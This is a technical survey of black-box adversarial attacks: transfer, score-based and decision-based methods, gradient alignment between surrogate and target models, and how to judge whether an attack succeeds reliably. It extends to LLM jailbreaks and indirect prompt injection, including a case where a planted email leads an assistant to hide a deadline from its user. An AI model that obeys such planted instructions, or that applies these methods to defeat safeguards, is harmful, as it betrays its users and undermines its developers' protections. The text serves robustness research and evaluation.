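# The limits of black-box attacks: what an adversary needs to know about a target model to succeed reliably

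## Adversarial inputs and what an attacker can see of a model

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model handle it wrongly, often in a way that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters. By 2013, two groups had independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks, according to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute. The subject now extends to chatbots and software agents built on large language models.

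How hard it is to make an adversarial input depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A neural network is a long calculation governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An attacker with *white-box access* knows the architecture and the weights, and can work out how any change to the input will change the output. An attacker with *black-box access* doesn't know the weights, and can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Each input sent, together with its output, is a *query*, and the model under attack is the *target model*. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a commercial model, because it runs on its owner's servers.

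### A panda and an email

The standard image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint, computed pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reproduces the pictures with the labels given by the image classifier GoogLeNet, which were "panda" at 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" at 99.3% after it. The two pictures look the same to a human. The pattern changed each colour value by about one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use.

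Language models have a different kind of weakness because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents they have fetched as text through the same channel. An attacker can therefore write text that the model treats as instructions. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes such text to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read later, and the user is often the victim.

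In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark a critical deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the assistant does both, and the user gets a summary that looks normal. Their public competition drew about 272,000 attempts of this general kind against 13 leading models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

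Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the test. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate on a more general test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By contrast, *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reports that 19.6% of runs were compromised on average.

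### What the gradient gives a white-box attacker

Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the panda pattern from GoogLeNet's weights, and the computation is short enough to give in full.

It begins with the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. When the model assigns 57.7% to the correct label, "panda", the loss is 0.55. When it assigns 99.3% to "gibbon", at most 0.7% is left for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

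A white-box attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. To do this, the attacker needs the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. For an image, the gradient is a list with one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

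The change must be limited, or the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. This limit is the *perturbation budget*, $\epsilon$. Most often it caps the change to each colour value separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Many of the defences tested in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) were designed for a budget of 8/255 on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset or 16/255 on the larger ones of ImageNet. Other attacks cap the overall length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or look for the smallest change that works. Text has no equally natural measure of change. In the email case, the attacker controlled only a fixed part of one message.

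The attacker also has to choose a goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a specific wrong label $t$ chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are usually much harder.

Goodfellow and his co-authors' recipe, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole budget in one step. The targeted form, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the untargeted one, goes downhill on the loss for the wanted label:

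$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

In words: for each colour value, look up whether raising or lowering it helps, then move it that way by the full $\epsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes can overturn a confident prediction. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A white-box attacker can do this because they know the sign of every weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$, the value in the panda example, the total shifts by roughly 1,050 times the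 average weight size. If an attacker doesn't know the weights and picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel. When the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is then only 2.7 times that size, nearly 400 times smaller for the same $\epsilon$. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply.

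One step is crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method aims at speed and does not find the smallest sufficient change. The stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.

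Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. If so, a white-box attacker can estimate the most damage such a method can do and can reliably cause about that much.

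In the same work, Mądry and his co-authors trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against attacks prepared on other networks, which gives a rough measure of how much less effective attacks are without access to the target network.

### What "black-box" leaves open

Researchers agree that a black-box attacker lacks the target model's weights and so cannot run a backward pass through it, but they differ on what the attacker does have. Under NIST's definition, the attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how it was trained. Dong and colleagues call an attacker black-box even if the attacker has the target's training data. Both conventions are reasonable, but a success rate measured under one is weak evidence of the success rate under the other.

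In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four axes according to what each attack assumes.

**Query access.** Some attackers cannot query the target before the real attack, such as a malware author with no way to query the victim's detector. Others can send inputs and use each answer to adjust the next one, within limits set by price, rate caps and fear of discovery. An attacker may have unlimited queries without access to the weights if the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine. *SoK* (2026), a later taxonomy of attackers who collude along a machine-learning pipeline, divides query access more finely into no access, one query, a fixed number $k$, and no limit.

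The target model may return only a label (*hard-label* feedback), the confidence scores of its few most likely labels (*top-k*), or the scores of all labels. Suya and his co-authors report that at 10,000 queries the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time. Extra information helps only if the attacker has a method for using it. The targeted attack they built for models that return only the top label and its score mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignores the score. Real services often return top-k scores, but their survey found only one earlier attack designed for this kind of feedback.

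**Quality of the attacker's data.** The survey defines quality as overlap with the target model's training data, in the kind of image or in the set of labels. The overlap may be complete, partial or absent.

**Quantity of the attacker's data.** The practical distinction is whether the attacker has enough examples to train a decent model or only a handful.

Pretrained models complicate the last two axes, because anyone can now download a capable image classifier. An attacker who downloads one trained on images similar to the target's training data benefits from those images without having them. Suya and colleagues therefore treat pretrained models as a sub-axis, where the attacker has no data of their own and the downloaded model's training data determines the data quality.

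*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) considers an attacker who can access the target model and has as few as 1,000 images from an unrelated domain, such as human faces when the target classifies birds. The attacker also has some public models that differ from the target in architecture and training data.

### Four families of attack

The main families of black-box attack occupy different places on these axes.

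| Family | Queries to the target | What the attacker reads | What the attacker brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None | Nothing | One or more surrogate models, usually from similar data |
| Score-based | Yes, often many | Confidence scores | Nothing beyond the input, in the basic form |
| Decision-based | Yes, often many | The final label | Often an example that already gets the wanted label |
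| Hybrid | Yes | Scores or labels | Surrogate models, sometimes data as well |

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker crafts an input on a *surrogate model*, which they hold in full, by following its gradient as above. They then use the finished input on the target without any feedback from it, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, trace this family to an attack in which the adversary held part of the original training data and queried the target to label it. Under Suya and colleagues' definitions, that attack would be a hybrid because it used queries as well as a surrogate.

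In a *score-based attack*, the attacker sends the model variants of an input, compares the confidence scores it returns, and keeps the changes that help. The attack needs no surrogate. According to Mahmood and Rathbun, one of the first widely accepted examples was ZOO (zeroth order optimization), which optimizes using function values without derivatives.

In a *decision-based attack* (or *hard-label attack*), the attacker sees only the final label. A small change to a picture usually leaves its label the same, so a common approach is to start from a picture that already gets the wanted label and shrink its difference from the original. This starting picture also gives the attacker information about the target. In *GuidedRay* (2026), a current attack of this type, the attacker has no access to the architecture, weights, gradients, scores or training data, but has at least one reference picture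 that the target already places in the wanted class.

A *hybrid attack* combines surrogates with queries. The attacker can use the surrogate to find promising starting points or directions for a query attack, or use the target's outputs to make the surrogate a better copy.

A transfer attacker never contacts the target before the real attempt, but needs prior knowledge to build or choose a surrogate. The attacker has to know what task the target performs and what kind of data it handles, and needs access to similar models. The literature usually assumes more. In the setting that Suya and colleagues found most explored, the attacker has a surrogate trained on data from the same distribution as the target's. Mądry and colleagues likewise describe transfer attackers as knowing the target's rough architecture and training set. Among attacks with no queries, no overlapping data and no pretrained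 model, Suya and colleagues found only one successful method, which manipulates the frequencies in an image. A score-based attacker can start with none of this and learn what is needed by querying the target. Because transfer attacks rely on prior knowledge rather than feedback from the target, the number of queries alone is a poor measure of how much an attacker knows.

The same axes apply to language models with some adjustment. NIST notes that query access varies in how much users can control the generation and in whether replies include *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. An attacker without the weights may still know a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which participants saw the whole conversation before their planted text, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could read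 the agent's response before submitting an attempt for judging. The researchers say that real attackers rarely have this much information, and they present their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound accounts for attackers' knowledge better than for their skill, because a few strong participants had an outsized influence on the results, and a stronger group might have done better with the same information.

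## What it means for an attack to succeed reliably

A report that an attack "works" can mean any of four things:

1. Some altered input fools some model.
2. An altered version of a given input fools a given target model.
3. The altered input does so at the first attempt.
4. The attacker knows that it worked.

The panda picture shows only that some input fools some model, which may be enough for a researcher who wants to prove that a weakness exists. A spammer facing thousands of mail filters can also use a method that beats only some of them. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, describe an attacker who needs much more reliability because he wants to get past an airport's face recognition system undetected. He has one target and one face, and can't risk a failed attempt. Katzir and Elovici argue that even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

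Being limited to a particular input can matter as much as being limited to a particular target. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a malware author, who can pick the program in a collection that is easiest to disguise, with someone who wants to tamper with one patient's scan and can't swap it for an easier one if it turns out to be a hard case.

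In the strict sense, an attack is reliable if it has a high probability of fooling the chosen target on the chosen input within the number of attempts the attacker can make, and if the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. Some targets withstand every change within the perturbation budget, so the fair benchmark is what a white-box attacker could achieve.

### What an average over targets leaves out

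Success rates for transfer attacks are often averages over many pairs of models. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, show how poorly such an average can predict success against a single target. They trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 fake images on each detector, with a budget of 8/255, and tested whether each of the other detectors classified them as real. The average success rate was 7.21% with one attack, AutoAttack, and 19.52% with another designed to make changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

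These averages combine results from similar and dissimilar pairs of detectors. With AutoAttack, success was about 22 percentage points higher when the two detectors shared a network design. With the other attack, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, adding about 21 and 19 points respectively. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was built can't tell whether to expect the high rate or the low one.

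Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one candidate worked, and found a success rate of 64.48% after excluding source detectors that had the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. But an attacker can only find out which candidate works on a given image by looking at the target's output. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who can test candidates on the target, while one who sends a single untested candidate should expect a success rate closer to the averages.

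*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar measure for jailbreaks, called union coverage, which is the share of harmful requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If union coverage is well above the best single variant's success rate, the variants succeed on different requests, and an attacker gains by trying several.

Average success rates can also mislead for language-model agents. Dziemian and colleagues took prompt injections that had succeeded against one model in their competition and replayed them on others. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. An average over all these targets would be far too high for the two Claude models. Attacks that had succeeded against the robust models transferred much more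 widely.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose that a transferred input fools the target 30% of the time. The attacker prepares ten candidates and gets a yes-or-no verdict from the target after each. If every candidate has its own independent 30% chance, all ten fail with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so the attacker finds one that works about 97% of the time. In general, $K$ independent attempts that each have a chance $p$ succeed at least once with probability

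$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Failures are not always independent, though. In some cases, the target may be immune to all of the attacker's candidates. If immunity explains every failure, the ten candidates succeed or fail together, and the success rate stays at 30% however many the attacker tries.

| Where the 30% comes from | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate has an independent 30% chance | 30% | 97% |
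| The target is immune in half the cases, and candidates have an independent 60% chance in the rest | 30% | 50% |
| The target is immune in 70% of cases, and every candidate works in the rest | 30% | 30% |

A first-attempt rate of 30% fits all three rows, so it can't show what ten attempts would achieve.

Getting verdicts on candidates is a separate advantage from getting more attempts. An attacker who can launch all ten candidates for real, and needs only one to get through, has the 97% chance without reading any replies. The airport traveller gets only one real attempt, so without verdicts beforehand, they must pick one of the ten at random and have a 30% chance of success, even if the candidates are independent.

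Mamede and colleagues' deepfake results look more like the lower rows. Their 64% success rate came from at least 60 candidates per image, made by running two attacks on each of 30 or more detectors. If each candidate had an independent chance of only 5%, at least one of the 60 would succeed about 95% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that many candidates failed on the same images and targets.

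Katzir and Elovici trained one surrogate and 100 targets to recognise handwritten digits, giving all 101 networks the same design and training data and varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images and counted how many targets each version fooled. On average, a version fooled 8% of the targets. Versions of the same image fooled nearly the same share of targets, with a standard deviation of 0.02, against 0.18 across all versions of all images. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%, and the standard deviation was 0.19 for versions of the same image and 0.45 across all versions.

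Success therefore depended heavily on the image, and most of the digit images had low rates. An attacker who had to use one of those images would gain little from making more versions of it. But the failures were only partly shared, since versions of one CIFAR-10 image didn't always fool the same targets. The low rates are also partly due to the method, which leaves each altered image very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, so a small difference between the surrogate and the target is enough to make the attack fail.

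The same request to a language model can fail once and succeed later, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher score came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the lower one from a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

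Chouldechova and her co-authors then ran their own test with 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more varied. More variety lowered the chance of success on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance per reply becomes a much larger chance over 49 replies.

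*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier jailbreak experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank as a power of the number of attempts. If every request had the same chance of success, it would shrink exponentially, which is much faster. One would expect this slower decline if some requests have a very small chance of success and keep failing long after the others have succeeded.

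### Whether the attacker can tell

For an image classifier, the returned label settles whether the attack worked. A reply from a language model needs a judge, either a person or another program, to decide whether it does what the attacker wanted. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge passes more failures from one model and misses more successes from the other.

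The same errors can mislead an attacker. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time, and the judge marks 90% of successes as successful but also 30% of failures. In 100 attempts, it will mark 27 real successes and 21 failures as successful, so a positive verdict is right only 56% of the time.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded when they were sent repeatedly without changes. The success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter evaluator, and 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading. An attacker relying on the refusal check would have wrongly believed that every request had worked.

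### What surrogates can show in advance

An attacker who sees no outputs from the target can still test candidates on surrogate models. In *SoK*, Suya and his co-authors examined whether surrogate results show when a candidate is ready to send to the target. They ran iterative attacks on four image classifiers at once, using 100 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested the current images on a separate target after each step.

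The attacks reached 100% success on the surrogates almost at once, while success on the target was still low, so stopping then would have been too early. When the researchers ran one targeted attack for longer, its success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

The loss on the surrogates also proved an unreliable guide, although it keeps changing after the attack has fooled all of them. In a targeted attack on an ordinary classifier, the surrogates' loss kept improving after success on the target had levelled off. In an untargeted attack on a classifier trained to resist such attacks, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end of the run. An attacker who waited for the loss to settle would have missed the peak. The researchers could see it only because they had the target's outputs at every step.

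*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models. The attack succeeded significantly more often when it sent the target every candidate from a search than when it sent only the one with the lowest loss on the surrogate.

An attacker can improve reliability by holding back some surrogates to test candidate adversarial examples. Levy and colleagues define a candidate's expected transferability as its chance of fooling a model drawn at random from all those that fit what the attacker knows about the target. They estimate this chance with three extra surrogates, ranking candidates higher when these models assign less confidence to the correct label. In their ImageNet tests with various surrogate-target pairs, unranked candidates fooled the target 20% to 60% of the time. With projected gradient descent, the standard attack, the top-ranked 5% fooled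 it at least 93% of the time.

That is close to first-attempt reliability without any queries, but only if the attacker can choose the image. When the image was fixed and the attacker could only choose among different alterations of it, the researchers describe the gains as modest in many situations. Results were also weaker on a small dataset of road signs, where some pairs of models had very low transfer rates to begin with.

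### The claim as an argument

The argument that a reliable attack needs more than transfer has four steps. "Plausible targets" here means all the models that fit what the attacker already knows.

1. Whether a transferred attack works depends on properties in which plausible targets differ.
2. Without answers from the target, the attacker cannot learn which case holds.
3. Answers remove this uncertainty at a rate set by what they reveal.
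4. Reliable attacks on a given target therefore generally need information about it beyond what transfer uses.

The differences between plausible targets may be too small to matter. The strongest reason to think so is that developers often use similar designs and data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight language models and found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models' internal representations were more alike. Researchers could test whether the differences matter by trying the same altered inputs on many plausible targets and counting how often the outcomes differ, keeping the alterations small because large ones inflate transfer rates.

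Levy and colleagues' ranking method is the best objection to the claim that only the target's responses can resolve the uncertainty. To settle the question, a test would fix both the image and the target, allow one real attempt, and compare a candidate chosen by ranking with one that the attacker has already tried on the target.

Attackers may also learn less from a model's replies than the replies contain. Some systems return almost nothing, and attackers may not know how to use what they do get. In *SoK*, for example, an attack that used the top score mostly did worse than one that ignored it. Testing this would require comparing attacks on the same target with the same budget and number of queries, varying only the detail of the replies.

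*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) provides a counterexample to this conclusion. The attacker has an open-source version of the detector and trains more models like it. With enough of them, a transfer attack becomes nearly as effective as a direct attack on the target. This attacker needs no answers from the target, but does know a great deal about how its owner trained it. A useful test would be to make the attacker guess the training method. If the result still holds, the conclusion is wrong, at least for this kind of system. If success drops sharply, the conclusion holds in a weaker form, in which detailed prior knowledge can take the place of answers.

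## Why an attack made on one model works on another

A transferred attack works when the input changes that cause errors in the surrogate also cause errors in the target. This depends mostly on how similarly the two models react to small changes in the input. Researchers can measure this similarity because they have both models, but an attacker has only the surrogate.

### The transfer procedure

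The attacker starts by choosing one or more surrogates, usually public models trained for the same task as the target. For a targeted attack, they pick a wrong label $t$ and look for a single change $\delta$, within the perturbation budget, that gives $t$ the lowest average loss over all $K$ surrogates:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x+\delta, t)$$

The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the image, using the average of the $K$ surrogates' gradients at each step. For an untargeted attack, they raise the average loss of the correct label instead. They then send the finished image to the target model.

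Szegedy and colleagues first studied transfer in 2013, between networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some of the networks were trained on the same images and others on separate sets. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used transfer against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. They trained each surrogate on labels that the service had given to synthetic images.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five labelled correctly. When they made untargeted attacks on one classifier and tried them on another, 61% to 95% succeeded, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks almost never produced the chosen label on a second model until the researchers optimised them against several classifiers at once.

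### How much of the effect carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much a surrogate-guided attack loses compared with a white-box one. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is roughly linear:

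$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

Suppose that the budget caps the overall length of the change at $\epsilon$. An attacker who has only the surrogate spends the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, so $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat{g}/\|\hat{g}\|$. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along $g$ itself and gets $\epsilon\|g\|$. The ratio of the two effects is $\cos\varphi$, the *gradient alignment*. The factor $\|g\|$ belongs to the target alone, so a target with small gradients resists both attackers.

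If the limit instead applies to the change in each colour value separately, the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient. Let $p$ be the share of the target's gradient, weighted by size, for which the surrogate has the right sign. The attacker gains on that share and loses on the rest, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the white-box effect becomes $2p-1$. With $p$ at 55%, the attack has 10% of the white-box effect.

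A cosine of 0.1 between a surrogate's gradient and the target's is large for an image. A random direction in $D$ dimensions has an expected squared cosine of $1/D$ with any fixed gradient. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to estimate the size of a gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so the typical cosine for a random direction is $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026, which is about one fortieth of the surrogate's.

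The table applies this to a target whose label a white-box attacker could change with a step of length 1, assuming the loss is exactly linear.

| Direction of the step | Cosine with the target's gradient | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradient | 1 | 1 |
| A surrogate's gradient | 0.1 | 10 |
| A typical random direction, with the better sign | 0.0026 | about 390 |

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 per value allows a perturbation with a total length of about 12. The perturbation in the surrogate's direction would just fit this budget, while the random one would far exceed it.

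This helps explain why most of Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks transferred between ImageNet models even though the models' gradients were close to orthogonal. The successful images had changed by a root-mean-square average of about 23 steps per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes of less than 2 steps were enough to fool the surrogate, but they transferred poorly. When the change is more than ten times larger, even a small positive cosine between the two models' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer.

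Demontis and colleagues tested the estimate on models that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box error rate. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images did about as well as those trained on all of them. The link between alignment and transfer also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features to a program. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found an even tighter relation among differently defended versions of a small classifier, where the cosine almost perfectly predicted transfer.

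### Shared and private parts of a gradient

Two models trained on the same data can still have gradients that point in different directions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) considers data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. In directions that lead off this surface, a network's gradient depends mainly on its random starting weights. For simple two-layer networks, the paper proves that two different sets of starting weights give almost uncorrelated gradients. This may partly explain why Katzir and Elovici's digit attacks so rarely transferred.

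One can think of each model's gradient as the sum of a part that all the models share and a private part. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes image attacks on commercial multimodal models this way, and places the private part mostly in fine, pixel-to-pixel detail. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates partly cancels the private parts.

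A simplified calculation shows how much averaging surrogates can help. Suppose that the gradients of any two models have a cosine of 0.1, and that the private parts of these gradients are unrelated and equally large. Averaging four surrogates raises the cosine with the target to about 0.18, and averaging ten raises it to 0.23. However many surrogates the attacker adds, the cosine cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, because the target's gradient has a private part that no surrogate contains. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs information from the target to exceed that limit.

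### Why dissimilar gradients don't rule out transfer

The cosine at the original image describes the models only at that point. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train groups of networks to resist attack, also accounts for how quickly the gradients change. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the loss gradient by more than $\beta d$. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient at the original image still approximates the gradient some distance away, and when $\beta = 0$ the linear estimate is exact.

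The paper then bounds the probability that one targeted attack of length at most $\epsilon$ fools two smooth models, $F$ and $G$, whose gradients are never longer than $B$. If the denominator is positive, the probability is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack, and $\overline{S}$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input.

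The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. To fool both models, a single change has to lower the loss of the wrong label on both. If the gradients are at an angle $\varphi$, every direction is at least $\varphi/2$ away from one of them. So even if the loss falls at the full rate $B$ on one model, it falls at no more than $B\cos(\varphi/2)$ on the other.

Even when the gradients are orthogonal, a direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so going from identical to orthogonal gradients lowers the term in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. If $\beta\epsilon^2$ is large, the denominator is no longer positive and the bound doesn't apply. So orthogonal gradients limit transfer only when the models are also smooth. But an attacker without access to the target doesn't know the halfway direction, because the target's gradient could be any of the many directions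 orthogonal to the surrogate's.

Without smoothness, two models' decision boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere and still lie close together. Suppose each boundary is a staircase with tiny steps, and one runs level wherever the other rises. Both climb the same slope side by side, so an input that crosses one will usually cross the other. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the decision boundaries of their ImageNet models lined up well even though the gradients did not.

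The paper also proves a lower bound on transfer. For targeted attacks it has the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the smallest cosine at any input, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the individual models and on how often the attack fools the surrogate. Even in the most favourable case, $C$ is at most 1 and $k$ is about 1.4, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the smallest cosine is above about 0.5. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers fall far below that, so the bound can't explain why attacks transfer between them.

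*TRS* supports the point about smoothness with an experiment on groups of CIFAR-10 networks that classify images together. When training only pushed the networks' gradients toward right angles to each other, a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 reduced the group's accuracy to zero. When training also made the networks smoother, accuracy under the same attack was 50.5%. This is indirect evidence about transfer, because the attacker had access to the whole group and smoothness can also make each network harder to attack.

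Recent work on commercial models still uses this kind of reasoning. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that, after a single step, its method does better on the target than a simpler method does. The proof assumes that the target's gradient changes slowly and that the surrogates' gradients relate to it in a particular way. An attacker without access to the target cannot check either assumption.

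### Where the linear account breaks down

Demontis and colleagues found cases where a transferred attack did more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget. This would be impossible if the linear estimate were exact, because a cosine can't exceed 1. These were poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, but the researchers cite a similar result for altered inputs. Their explanation is that a white-box attack on a model with a rugged loss can get stuck at a poor solution, while a smoother surrogate helps the attacker get past it.

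Smoothness also helps explain why some of the best surrogates are models lightly trained to resist attacks. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) built attacks on two ImageNet surrogates with the same design and tested them on four ordinary classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate succeeded 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for attacks from the surrogate trained to resist them. They then varied the strength of that training and tested the attacks on a single target.

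| Budget used in training the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

These rates include images the target gets wrong without an attack, but that share is the same in every row, so it can't explain the differences.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute this rise and fall to two opposing effects. Stronger training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. They suspect this happens because the altered training images no longer resemble the data that ordinary models learn from. Demontis and colleagues had advised attackers to use simple, strongly regularised surrogates. Zhang and colleagues found that this advice doesn't always hold, because a very smooth surrogate can still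 have gradients that differ from the target's.

The evidence is less consistent on which targets such surrogates can fool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that its attacks work across many families of classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer only from one attack-resistant classifier to another. In its tests, attack-resistant and ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity in their sensitivity to attack, and attacks transferred weakly between them. The studies used different models and scored success differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

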